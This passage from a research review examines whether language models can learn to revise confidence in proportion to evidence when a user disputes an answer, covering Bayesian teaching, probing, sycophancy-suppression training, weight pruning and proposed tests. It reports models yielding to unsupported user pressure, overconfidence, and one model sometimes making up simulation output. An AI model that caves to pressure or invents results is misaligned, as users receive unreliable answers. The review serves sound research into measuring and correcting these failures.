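Finally, the trainer should keep whole kinds of argument out of training. A model could memorize that a conflicting date is worth −1.39 and an arithmetic check somewhat more, then do well on new examples of both without being able to weigh any other kind of argument. Its response to counterexamples is a better test of that ability if it never saw one in training. Existing methods transfer unevenly. When Laban and colleagues trained on a single task, the average loss of accuracy after a challenge grew from 9.5 points to at least 17. Training on three tasks helped, but the two best models still lost 12 to 13 points on the hardest tasks and challenges,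 which had been left out of training.

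## Whether models can learn to update in proportion

Researchers need to know how large the correct update is to tell whether a model has learned to update in proportion. The clearest evidence therefore comes from artificial tasks in which a program can calculate the exact posterior. In these tasks, training can bring a model's updates close to those given by Bayes' rule. It is much less certain that this ability carries over to a user's argument, for which nobody can calculate the correct update.

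### Learning from an ideal Bayesian's guesses

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend flights to simulated users over five rounds. In each round, the model saw three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommended one. The user then said which flight they preferred but not why, so the model had to infer what the user cared about.

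Each simulated user gives each of the four features a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and picks the flight with the highest weighted total. Excluding the user who gives every feature a weight of 0 leaves 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, few enough for a program called the Bayesian Assistant to apply Bayes' rule exactly. It starts by treating all 624 as equally likely. After each choice, it rules out every user who would have chosen differently, then recommends the flight that best fits the average weights of those who remain.

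Qiu and colleagues tested the Assistant and the models on new sets of flights. After five rounds the Assistant picked the user's preferred flight 81% of the time. Three open models scored 37% or 38%, barely above the 33% expected by chance and hardly better than after one round. Neither asking Gemma 2 9B to reason step by step nor giving it 30 rounds instead of five made much difference.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 6,240 conversations. One version of each model learned from the flights the user preferred, and another from the Assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds.

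| Model | Untrained | Trained on true answers | Trained on the Assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Training on wrong answers doesn't help in itself. When the researchers replaced 40% of the true answers with random wrong ones, Gemma reached only 45%. The Assistant's starting assumptions mattered less. The model trained on the Assistant's guesses reached 66% even when the Assistant began with a prior that contradicted Gemma's own expectations about travellers.

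The skill also carried over to tasks the models had not trained on. In hotel recommendations, accuracy rose from 36–41% to 59–66%. In a shopping task with real product descriptions, it rose from 43–59% to 69–73%, although models trained directly on shopping did better, at 81–84%. The advantage over training on true answers shrank to 3–12 points in this task.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether Gemma learned more from more informative choices. A choice between flights that differ only in price is strong evidence of how the user feels about price, while a choice between flights that differ in everything is weaker evidence about any one feature. The researchers measured how much each set of choices raised the log probability of the user's true preferences, both for the Assistant and in Gemma's ratings of those preferences. Before training, Gemma's gains were only weakly related to the Assistant's.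 After training, Gemma gained more from more informative choices up to a point, after which its gains levelled off while the Assistant's kept growing. So the model had learned to respond to the strength of evidence when it was weak or moderate, but not when it was strongest.

### Why guesses taught more than answers

Suppose the conversation makes it 60% likely that the user will prefer flight A, and 20% likely for each of B and C. In training conversations like this one, the true answer is B or C 40% of the time, and those examples push the model towards a flight the evidence did not favour. The Assistant recommends A every time. Its guesses depend only on information the model also has, so they are less noisy than the true answers, as are the exact probabilities that Morad and colleagues analysed. But noise may not be the whole explanation, because Qiu and colleagues saw no significant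 improvement when they trained on more conversations.

Training on the Assistant's guesses can make a model overconfident. A model that fitted them perfectly would give flight A a probability of 1, rather than the 0.60 it would learn by fitting the true answers perfectly. Training on the Assistant's full probabilities (0.60, 0.20 and 0.20) would keep the noise low and teach the right degree of confidence. Qiu and colleagues suggest this for future work.

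Exact inference can also go wrong when its likelihoods are wrong. The Assistant assumes that users always choose according to their preferences, so one careless choice makes it permanently rule out the true preferences. When 500 people replaced the simulated users, their choices often conflicted with their stated preferences, and the models trained on the Assistant's guesses outperformed the Assistant. A trainer who builds targets for arguments risks the same problem, because a target that assumes critics never make mistakes would teach a model to give in to every critic.

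### What changed inside the model

The recommendations alone don't show whether a model tracks the user's likely preferences or reaches good answers some other way. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the same fine-tuned models, mainly Gemma. The model trained on guesses matched the Assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on true answers.

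The fine-tuned models put more probability on their chosen flight than the Assistant did, as one would expect from training on single choices. But the model trained on guesses was more likely to be unsure when the Assistant was unsure. The spread of its probabilities had a correlation of 0.61 with the spread of the Assistant's, compared with 0.30 for the other model. When it disagreed with the Assistant, it also leaned more towards the Assistant's second choice than towards the Assistant's last.

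Tsvilodub and colleagues then used probes to look for the parts of Bayes' rule in the models' activations. In both fine-tuned models, estimates of the prior, the latest update and the posterior became readable in the middle layers, roughly layers 15 to 25 of 42. These estimates were closer to the Assistant's in the model trained on guesses. The probes found almost nothing in the untrained model.

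A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also tested whether changing that information changed the model's recommendations. They averaged the activations from conversations with users who strongly favoured, say, cheap flights, and blended that average into the model's activations while it read another conversation. If the model uses its beliefs, its recommendation should change when the new belief implies a different flight and otherwise stay the same. The table gives accuracy averaged over those two kinds of case, with the blended activations taken from either the same model or the other one.

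| Model making the recommendation | Belief from the model trained on guesses | Belief from the model trained on true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on guesses | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Trained on true answers | 0.61 | 0.52 |

A score of 0.52 is close to chance, so the model trained on true answers hardly responded to its own belief pattern. Transplanting better beliefs into it raised the score, but not to 0.77, which suggests that training on guesses improved both the beliefs and the model's use of them. Part of the remaining gap could come from the transplant itself, since one model may not process another's activations correctly.

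A separate calculation supports this reading. The researchers calculated exactly which flight was best according to the preferences decoded from each model. For the model trained on guesses, this raised agreement with the Assistant only from 84% to 86%. For the other model, it raised agreement from 69% to 78%, so that model encoded information it did not use. The better model's remaining disagreement with the Assistant therefore seems to come mostly from inaccurate beliefs, although the probes may also have missed some of what it encodes.

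How the model reaches its beliefs doesn't neatly follow Bayes' rule either. An ideal reasoner gets the same answer whether it updates after each round, using the last posterior as the next prior, or takes in all the evidence at once. When Tsvilodub and colleagues restricted the flow of information inside the model to one route, agreement fell from 84% to 68% for the all-at-once route and to 56% for the round-by-round route. When someone disputes its answer, a model that works this way may form a new probability from the whole conversation, including its own visible answer, rather than adjust a stored one. That would fit the effect of visible answers in the latitude experiment.

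### Working out the posterior in writing

The flight experiments used small models that answered without reasoning first. Newer models can do much better on some problems without special training. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six laboratory experiments. The prompt gives the prior probability of each class and the distributions that link the classes to experimental results. After each experiment, the model states a probability for every class.

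Without reasoning, even recent models ended up with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true class than an ideal Bayesian agent. Newer models often identified the most likely class but gave it far too much or too little probability, an error that doesn't show up in accuracy scores. With reasoning, their posteriors were nearly exact. They set up Bayes' rule correctly, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

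In a harder version, no formula gives the likelihoods, so the model has to estimate them by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but couldn't run one, and sometimes made up the output. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

*Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* (2026) suggests the same. In that study, longer reasoning brought large gains in drawing conclusions from evidence but only modest gains in choosing what evidence to collect.

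These results show that some current models can do the calculation, at least when someone supplies the likelihoods, which no one does when an answer is disputed. Filbry and colleagues came closer to that situation with the game of 20 Questions, where they compared a model's beliefs about a hidden animal with the posterior implied by its own likelihoods. Reasoning helped here as well, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions, though those likelihoods could still be wrong.

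Filbry and colleagues also found that models often give inconsistent probabilities, which complicates measuring confidence before and after a challenge. They asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring above one threshold and above a higher one, and checked whether the answers were consistent. When they asked in separate chats, almost every model broke the rule being tested in more than half of the scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in only 10% of scenarios when they asked in a single chat. A model that can see its earlier answers can make the next one fit. Measuring confidence in separate chats prevents this, but the measurements may then differ for reasons unrelated to the challenge, which makes the control conversation with an uninformative message more important.

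### Poor priors or poor updates?

Some errors that look like bad updating begin with a bad prior. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that open models gave to "heads" before and after seeing a series of flips. Every model favoured heads at the start. Models without instruction training gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% even when the prompt described a coin with a different bias. Example flips worked better than the description. After three flips, the predictions were much closer to the coin's true bias, but they still did not match it after 100.

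The researchers conclude that the models broadly follow Bayes' rule and that most of their error comes from their priors. This is another reason for a trainer to score the first stated probability as well as the second.

Their own results suggest that the updates have a fault too. The predictions fit Bayes' rule best when older flips counted for less. In that version, each new flip first shrinks the existing counts by a factor γ:

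heads ← γ × heads + 1 if the flip is heads, or + 0 if it is tails

and the count of tails works the same way. At γ = 1 this is the ordinary rule. At γ = 0.9, an illustrative value, the two counts can never add up to more than ten flips' worth of evidence, however many flips the model has seen. Forgetting was useful in this experiment, because the coin's bias changed from 75% heads to 25% halfway through. For a coin that stays the same, it throws away good evidence.

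Shrinking old counts is much the same error as the low prior weight that Kawada and Kellis measured, where each new message erased part of what the model had believed. A review, *Everything Is Prediction* (2026), also notes that language models' predictions depend on the order of the examples, though order shouldn't matter when the examples are independent. Poor priors may well explain most of the error with coins, but forgetting the prior does particular damage when an answer is disputed.

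### Acting on a stated belief

A model can write down a reasonable belief and then act against it. Sin and colleagues found this in the simulated puzzles described earlier, where a model gathers clues about a hidden answer and decides when to stop. They had models write down, before each action, which answers were still possible. On turns when the evidence was insufficient and the model's own note still listed several answers, untrained models gave a final answer 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and the puzzles.

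Their method, reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs, uses the rules built into the simulator. After every action, a program lists the hidden answers that fit everything the model has observed, which gives the exact posterior. A calculated teacher then scores answering now against taking another look. The score for answering is the log of the probability of being right, with a small discount for time, and the score for another look is the expected value of the new evidence. The reward is the log of the probability that the teacher would take the model's action. Guessing between the last two cups is penalized heavily because the teacher would guess there with a probability of only about 0.0006, while an unnecessary extra look incurs only the small time discount.

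After training, models gave answers that contradicted their own notes on 0.1% to 2.2% of such turns. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average across three models and three sets of tasks. It rose by 14 to 33 points in simulated kitchens, which the models had not trained on and where no exact posterior was available.

The training made the models wait for more evidence but did not make them better at reading it. On the puzzles used in training, accuracy rose by 18 points. Sin and colleagues attribute a gain of about 27 points to waiting for more evidence and a loss of about 8 to lower accuracy at the same level of evidence.

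Adding a reward for the written beliefs made the notes of two of the three models exact more often, but did not raise any model's accuracy. One model, Qwen3-VL-4B, also relied too heavily on its notes. When its note listed a single answer although the evidence still allowed several, it gave that answer 95% of the time, compared with 44% for a similar model trained without the extra reward. Rewarding the notes alone left accuracy unchanged on the training puzzles and lowered it on the others.

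Qiu and colleagues found a similar split between beliefs and choices. When they trained Gemma to state the user's most likely preferences, a program that used those stated preferences picked the right flight 79% of the time, but Gemma's own recommendations were right only 55% of the time. Training on both preferences and recommendations raised the accuracy of Gemma's recommendations to 78% and left the program's at 79%. Training Qwen on recommendations alone produced the opposite split. The accuracy of its recommendations rose from 37% to 68%, but its stated preferences remained almost as uninformative as before.

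A model trained to lower its stated confidence after a good objection might still defend its answer as firmly as before. Rewarding both the stated confidence and the reply seems sensible, but Sin and colleagues found that adding a reward for beliefs doesn't always help. The notes in their experiment list possible answers without probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether beliefs moved by the right amount.

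### From puzzles to arguments

Disputed answers are harder than these tasks because the likelihoods are harder to estimate. To judge how probable an objection would be if the answer were wrong, a model has to consider the many ways the answer could be wrong, what the user knows, and why the user raised this point and not another. These tasks are often described as simpler because they have few hypotheses, but in one sense a disputed answer has even fewer, since it is either right or wrong.

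The simulated travellers also always report their preferences truthfully, so the model gets no practice in doubting a user. Adding random choices tests whether it can cope with a careless user, but not with one who insists on a mistake. One task in the benchmark by Samanta and colleagues does filter the evidence through a user's persona, but they used it to test models, not to train them. The successful transfer to hotels and shopping doesn't settle the question either, because the evidence there was still a series of choices.

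Several training studies cross part of the gap.

| Study | Evidence the model receives | Does anyone dispute its answer? | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | A user's choices | Yes, but always truthfully | Matching an ideal Bayesian's guess |
| Igoe and colleagues | Structured summaries of experiments | No | Accurate probabilities |
| Yang and Yeung | Another source's answer and stated reliability | Yes | The right decision to keep or switch |
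| *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) | Other models' arguments and confidence | Yes | Correct answers and calibrated confidence |

Igoe and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model can learn unknown weights from outcomes, but their study did not expose the model to disagreement. Yang and Yeung included disagreement, but their model performed poorly when a phrase replaced the percentage, which suggests that models may also perform poorly with arguments in ordinary language.

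*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* comes closest to addressing the full problem. It uses reinforcement learning to train debating models to state calibrated confidence, and then to use one another's confidence when they revise their answers. A model could do well in this training by trusting whichever opponent states the highest confidence, without weighing the argument. Rewarding calibrated confidence in the revised answer also doesn't show that the model's confidence in its original answer changed by the right amount.

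Debates between models without such training show that they have much to learn. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated causal questions. Models that kept their answer after criticism did not lower their confidence, and those that changed it usually became much more confident. More confident opponents also persuaded more often. These responses are not always wrong, since a weak criticism from a capable opponent can be a reason for more confidence. But the models never reported confidence below 60%, which left little room to express serious doubt.

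In forecasting, the evidence is messier than in the puzzles, and the outcome eventually settles the question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* compares a model's revisions with those Bayes' rule would give, using likelihoods that a model estimates. The researchers remove the current probability from the model's notes before asking for those estimates, so that it doesn't influence how the model rates the new evidence. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trains models directly on outcomes. The researchers leave out GRPO's division by the spread of rewards and the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, because each would change what the scoring rule rewards. But the reward applies to one final forecast, not to the probabilities before and after someone disputes it.

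### The experiment that is missing

A direct test would use ordinary questions with known answers, and objections written by a critic who doesn't know those answers. The model would state the probability that its original answer is correct before and after each objection. One group of models would receive a Brier-based reward for both probabilities. Another group would see the same conversations but receive a reward only for a correct final answer. No published study appears to have made this comparison with free-text counterarguments.

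A third group could test whether graded supervision still helps when the targets are estimates. The researcher would use outcomes to estimate a weight for each band of objections, as suggested earlier, and reward the model for moving by that amount. If half the disputed answers in a band are right, 400 objections are enough to estimate their log odds to within about 0.2, or about 14% of the strong objection's weight of −1.39.

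The main result would be how much the model's log odds shift for each unit of an objection's measured weight, tested on kinds of objection absent from its training. A figure near 1 would mean the model had learned to adjust its confidence in proportion to that weight. A model that had only learned to lower its confidence by a fixed amount whenever someone objected would score near 0, even if its average probability were perfectly calibrated.

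If the models failed, the researcher could look for the reason with a cheaper experiment that adds one difficulty at a time to a task with an exact posterior. In the protein task, for instance, a second person could first report a laboratory result in ordinary prose, then report only the results that favour their view, and finally insist on a conclusion that the results don't support. As long as the researcher sets the rule for choosing what that person says, a program can still calculate the correct posterior at each stage. A model that failed at the first stage would need to get better at judging evidence in prose, while one that failed only at the last would need training to resist pressure.

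## Testing for giving in and for stubbornness together

Many benchmarks test only for sycophancy or only for accepting corrections, so a model can pass by ignoring everyone in the first case or agreeing with everyone in the second. *FIGS* (2026) applied the flip count from SYCON Bench, which puts models through five rounds of pushback, to scenarios that called for a correction. Of the 25 flips it counted, 14 were correct updates.

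### Fitting a line to the shifts

An evaluator can test for proportional updating by sending challenges of different known weights, plotting the observed shifts in log odds against the warranted ones, and fitting a straight line:

observed shift = intercept + slope × warranted shift

If a model updates in proportion to the evidence, the line relating its change in confidence to the strength of the evidence has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The intercept is how far the model moves when the challenge contains no evidence, so a negative intercept means the model gives in. The slope is how far it moves for each unit of evidence, so a slope below 1 means it responds too little to differences in strength. This test follows from the definition of proportional updating and is not a published benchmark.

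The table shows two models that fail in different ways.

| Challenge | Warranted shift | Yielding model | Stubborn model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Weak objection | −0.5 | −1.7 | −0.1 |
| Strong objection | −2.0 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| **Fitted intercept** | 0 | −1.52 | −0.01 |
| **Fitted slope** | 1 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The slopes come from ordinary least squares, which divides the sum of (x − mean x)(y − mean y) by the sum of (x − mean x)², where x is the warranted shift and y is the observed shift. The slope is 0.63/2.17 for the yielding model and 0.32/2.17 for the stubborn one.

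A test with only strong objections would make the yielding model look almost perfect, and a test with only empty challenges would do the same for the stubborn model. A single averaged error score wouldn't separate them well either, because their root mean square errors are nearly equal (1.1 for the yielding model and 1.0 for the stubborn one), even though they need opposite corrections.

The yielding model moves too much in response to weak objections and too little in response to strong ones. Its line crosses the correct one at a warranted shift of about −2.1, and an objection with a weight of −4 would shift it by only −2.7. It shifts a lot in response to "Are you sure?" and only slightly more in response to a near-proof.

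Both coefficients can also be wrong in the other direction. In the earlier example, a visible answer adds a bonus of 1.5 and the model doubles the weight of any opposition, so the intercept is +1.5 and the slope is 2. Igoe and colleagues fitted their line with the axes swapped, so their slope of 0.13 meant overreaction, whereas a slope that low here would mean stubbornness.

### What can distort the line

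Evaluators should measure the intercept against the neutral-message control described earlier, because confidence can change even when a message contains nothing useful. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026), informative hints changed models' confidence significantly in 27 of 40 comparisons, and placebo hints did so in 18.

Errors in the warranted shifts flatten the slope. If each estimated weight in the example above had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, a perfectly proportional model would appear to have a slope of 0.74 and an intercept of −0.21, so it would look both slightly stubborn and slightly yielding. The evaluator can avoid the false intercept by measuring the intercept directly from the empty challenges, whose weight is zero by construction.

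A low slope can also come from reports that don't move at all. Jhang found that 16% to 29% of new sentences left the stated probability unchanged in locally run models, possibly because the models tend to give round numbers. If a model doesn't change its report after 30% of objections and responds correctly to the rest, its slope is 0.7, the same as if it moved 70% of the right distance every time. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a study of people receiving feedback from an AI, distinguishes these cases by first modelling whether a report moves and then how far, a method that would also work for language models.

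Starting confidence matters too. Economists often give the prior its own weight, a practice that *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) traces to work by Grether in 1980:

log odds after = intercept + w × log odds before + slope × warranted shift

*Who is More Bayesian* (2025), which compares people with ChatGPT, uses a model of this kind, in which a Bayesian has coefficients of 0 for the intercept, 1 for the prior and 1 for the evidence. If w, the coefficient on the prior, is 0.4, which is within the range that Kawada and Kellis measured, the language model's log odds fall by 0.83 from a starting confidence of 0.80 and by 2.76 from 0.99, before any evidence is counted. Leaving the prior out of the fit would put that loss into the intercept. The evaluator should therefore include answers that start at different levels of confidence and estimate all three coefficients.

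Objections and supporting arguments also need separate lines, because a single line through both would average the two responses. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) had models revise their estimates of patients' ventilation risk after matched evidence of improvement or deterioration. Evidence of deterioration moved the estimates further, by 4.8 percentage points when the evidence was subtle and 19.7 when it was strong. Estimates near 0 or 1 have less room to move one way, which explained part of the gap for subtle evidence but not for stronger evidence.

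### The nearest published measurement

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) plots observed against expected shifts in belief for base models, which have not been trained as assistants. In one case, the text names either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen as a favourite author, and the evidence is a stated preference for reading social observers. The expected shift is the log ratio of the probabilities the model gives this evidence when the text names Shakespeare and when it names Austen. The observed shift is how much the evidence changes the model's log odds between the two authors.

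Their main measure is the correlation between the two, which rose with model size. But correlation ignores scale, so a model that always moved a tenth of the right distance would have a perfect correlation of 1. They also report gradients, which are more revealing because they capture scale. Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.74 but a gradient of 0.46, and gradients across the ten models they compared ranged from 0.30 to 0.48.

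Noise in the expected shifts could explain part of this shortfall, but not all of it. Even if noise caused all the scatter, the true gradient would be the measured one divided by the squared correlation. For Llama 3.1 8B that is 0.84, still below 1. Imran and colleagues suspect that the shortfall has to do with the evidence being much less probable as text than the names.

The experiment can't show whether these models give in. Nobody disputes an answer, and the order of the two names is arbitrary, so an intercept would have no clear meaning.

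### Training against pressure can also reduce correction

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* measures a yielding rate, which is how often pressure overturns right answers, and an updating rate, which is how often a reference note corrects wrong ones. To apply pressure, the user named a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" A second version of the evidence test presented the same reference note as the user's own opinion.

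The researchers trained four small open models with direct preference optimization on pairs that rewarded resisting pressure, pairs that rewarded using evidence, or both. They used questions about misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and obscure facts (PopQA), along with true-or-false claims (EX-FEVER) and math problems (AQuA). The table gives some of the changes for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points.

| Questions | Training | Yielding | Updating on a note | Updating on the user's version |
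|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false claims | Resisting pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| True-or-false claims | Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| Obscure facts | Resisting pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Mathematics | Using evidence | +11.7 | +15.0 | −3.0 |
| Mathematics | Both | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

Training against pressure alone did severe damage on true-or-false claims, which training on both goals repaired. On obscure facts, training against pressure alone improved both behaviours. The trade-off is therefore common but not inevitable. Joint training still improved one measure while worsening another in seven of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Qwen3 8B, which yielded least to begin with, was the hardest to improve, and training it to resist pressure made it yield more on all four question sets.

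The updating rate may partly measure copying. For example, when the question is what Magdeburg is the capital of, the note begins by stating that it is the capital of Saxony-Anhalt. Tran found that when a model repeated an error after the user asked again, evidence corrected it only if the evidence contained the answer. A model could therefore score well on such notes without being able to weigh an argument that only implies the answer.

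To look for a cause inside the models, the researchers estimated how much each neuron and attention head contributed to moving the model between the right answer and a wrong one, once under pressure and once with evidence. On TruthfulQA, the two lists of the 50 most important neurons shared 32 to 45, depending on the model, and the two lists of the 50 most important attention heads shared 26 to 35. Random selection would produce almost no overlap. Copying the activations of the 5,000 most important components into a conversation without feedback reproduced 63% to 85% of the feedback's effect on PopQA.

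That is good evidence that these components matter, but random selection is a weak baseline. Both analyses measure influence on the same choice between a right and a wrong answer, so components that help the model output any answer could appear in both lists. A fairer baseline would be the overlap with components that influence the choice when the answer changes for an unrelated reason.

### Who makes the claim, and who sees the answer

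Shapira and colleagues studied the link between the two behaviours by keeping a false claim fixed and changing its source. Four leading models followed claims from experts, textbooks and lookup tools far more often than the same claims from the user. They followed the user somewhat more often than an unnamed third party. When the user and an expert backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the expert's.

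The researchers also told the model either that the user would see its answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions, and separate checks showed that the models understood who would see the answer. This counts against the idea that models agree only to win approval in the moment. However, both prompts also said that the model's score depended only on factual correctness, which may have reduced the incentive to flatter. A model could also have learned to agree during training and keep doing so even when the user won't see its answer.

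In the comparison described earlier, Claude Opus 5 seldom adopted suggestions from either the user or a reliable source. That looks like the stubborn model in the worked example, though Claude Opus 5 may just have started with firmer answers.

Shapira and colleagues added instructions against sycophancy to the prompt, which avoids comparing models with different starting confidence. Within a single model, these instructions reduced deference to credible sources as well as to the user, and the two reductions had a 0.87 correlation across the leading models. Igoe and colleagues, who measured log odds directly, found that 16 experimental results moved Opus 5 the least of the models they tested. Its average shift towards the truth was about 0.32, compared with 1.01 for an untrained Qwen3. But Qwen3's individual shifts were far too large, so a smaller shift isn't necessarily worse.

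### Removing 1,000 weights

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the two behaviours depend on the same parts of a model. They collected 512 examples in which a model gave way to a user and estimated how much setting each weight to zero would reduce the probability of those replies. They excluded weights that mattered for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the model's billions of other weights to zero.

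Llama 3.1 8B then gave way to the user on 37.5% of new questions instead of 57.4%, while removing 1,000 random weights of similar size changed nothing. The model's general abilities stayed mostly intact, but it also responded less to reliable sources, including when they were right. When a reliable source named the correct answer to a question the model had got wrong, the answer's log odds rose by 2.86 instead of 6.14. For Qwen2.5 7B, the increase fell from 24.86 to 18.72.

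A smaller shift can be closer to what the evidence warrants. Some of the sources were described as 90% accurate. On a four-option question, if such a source's errors are spread evenly across the three wrong answers, it warrants a shift of ln(0.9/0.033), or 3.3, towards the answer it names. Llama's shift was nearly twice that before pruning and close to 3.3 afterwards.

The line test helps show what went wrong. If we assume that a user's bare claim warrants no shift and every reliable source warrants a shift of 3.3, we can calculate a rough slope for each model from its shifts towards a wrong answer.

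| Model | Shift after the user's claim | Shift after a reliable source's claim | Implied slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 5.59 | 6.49 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pruned | 3.63 | 3.88 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 16.37 | 24.97 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pruned | 9.42 | 15.91 | 2.0 |

These slopes are crude, because the sources also include textbooks and experts with no stated accuracy and because raw token probabilities exaggerate log odds, but their direction is still informative. Pruning reduced the response to unsupported claims, which is an improvement, but it also reduced the difference between the responses to unsupported and reliable claims, and the pruned Llama barely distinguished the two.

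Shapira and colleagues selected 1,000 weights again using only examples about reliable sources, and about a third matched the original selection. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave 70% to 85% overlap, and a selection based on recalling facts gave much less than a third. This is a stronger comparison than one with randomly chosen weights. The results suggest that the mechanisms partly overlap, which leaves some room to change one without the other.

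### When the model has room to reason

Lee reports a more hopeful result in *Room to Reconsider*, where longer replies helped models correct mistakes after an empty challenge. On a set of science questions, giving Qwen3-4B 1,024 tokens instead of 96 raised the share of wrong answers it corrected from 21.3% to 49.6%, while the share of right answers it abandoned stayed at 3.6%.

Lee then tested whether correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones both come from a single tendency to switch. Lee trained a probe to predict which wrong answers the model would correct, then checked whether it could also predict which right answers the model would abandon. It could when replies were short, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 (0.5 is chance), but the AUROC fell to between 0.41 and 0.49 when replies were long. The probe reads the model's activations before the reply starts, so the difference must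 come from the reasoning that follows.

This may explain some of the trade-off in the other experiments. Shapira and colleagues asked for only an option letter, which is closer to Lee's short replies. A model that can't work through the question decides mostly by its general readiness to switch answers, so changing that readiness affects good and bad switches alike. When Lee steered Qwen3-4B's activations while it answered without reasoning, the rate at which it abandoned right answers fell from 6.1% to zero, but the rate at which it corrected wrong ones also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%.

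Lee's paper also gives a reason to doubt a finding in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. That study reports that the average changes in activations under pressure and with evidence point in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.40 to 0.84. Lee initially found a similarity of 0.785 between comparable directions, but withdrew the result because shuffling the labels produced values of 0.6 to 0.9. The other study computes both directions by comparing conversations with and without a second message, so some of the similarity may just reflect receiving a second message.

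Still, Lee's result doesn't settle the matter, because the challenge never included evidence. The experiment tested whether models can rethink an answer, but not whether they can weigh evidence. The models also had at most 8 billion parameters, and Lee didn't test steering on Qwen with long replies. Repeating the pruning and the preference training with room to reason would show how much of the trade-off remains.

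### Predicting the update from the prior

The line test needs a warranted shift for each challenge. When nobody can supply one, a weaker test needs only the model's own probabilities. A Bayesian can't expect to move in a particular direction, since anyone who expects to be less confident tomorrow should be less confident today. Statisticians call this the martingale property. In the earlier example of a critic who looks for a conflicting date, the two possible posteriors average 0.24 × 0.50 + 0.76 × 0.89, or 0.80, the same as the prior.

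He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn it into a measure by fitting

change in probability = β₀ + β₁ × prior probability

The Martingale Score is β₁, and it should be zero. A positive score means beliefs above the average tend to rise relative to those below it, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. At a score of 0.10, a model that starts at 0.80 moves up by 0.03 more at each step than one that starts at 0.50.

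They tested six models on forecasting questions, opinions from a Reddit debate forum and decisions on whether to accept academic papers. A judge model, GPT-4o, read each step of a model's reasoning and estimated the probability it expressed. When models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had positive scores. The average was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. Prompting the model to consider that it might be wrong hardly helped, as the average was 0.072, compared with 0.075 for no prompt. Having a model debate a copy of itself reduced entrenchment more.

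Sound reasoning can produce a positive score if a model's first estimate is too cautious, because it should then push the estimate further in the same direction. But in forecasting, scores further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores, which suggests that the reasoning often added confidence without adding accuracy. Noise is a less likely explanation for a positive score, because a first reading that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a fall, which lowers the score. If true priors had a standard deviation of 0.25 and independent reading errors had one of 0.10, a perfect updater would score −0.14. However, the judge fills in all the steps together, so its errors may not be independent.

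The score has serious limits as a test of disputed answers. He and colleagues measured only a model's own reasoning, not its response to new evidence. More importantly, a model that never changes its probability gets a perfect score of zero. So does a model that lowers every probability by 0.20 when anyone objects, because the drop doesn't depend on the prior. The constant β₀ would reveal the second model, but only in a test with a realistic mix of messages, because a good model's confidence should also fall on average when every message is an objection.

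For the same reason, it would be risky to train only for the martingale property. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, trained models on a related condition. They had a model answer the same question repeatedly while seeing its earlier answers, and found that its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling. Fine-tuning against this drift made the probabilities more stable without lowering accuracy. The probabilities should be stable in this setting because a model's own repeated answers contain no new evidence, but a user's argument may contain some, so a model that stayed just as stable after hearing one could be stubborn.

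### An acceptance checklist

The limits below are a suggestion, not an established standard. The 95% margins of error are about 0.16 for the intercept and 0.13 for the slope if 300 challenges are split equally among the three strengths in the worked example and individual shifts vary around the line with a standard deviation of 1.

| Check | What to run | Result to require |
|---|---|---|
| Empty challenges | Challenges sent regardless of correctness, compared with a neutral message | Average shift within 0.2 of zero |
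| Graded arguments | Several strengths, with separate lines for objections and support | Slope between 0.8 and 1.2 |
| Held-out argument types | Kinds of argument that were absent from training | The same limits |
| Repeated challenges | One objection three times, then a new independent one | A shift only after the first and the new one |
| Probability and action | A decision that should depend on the stated probability | Decisions that match it |

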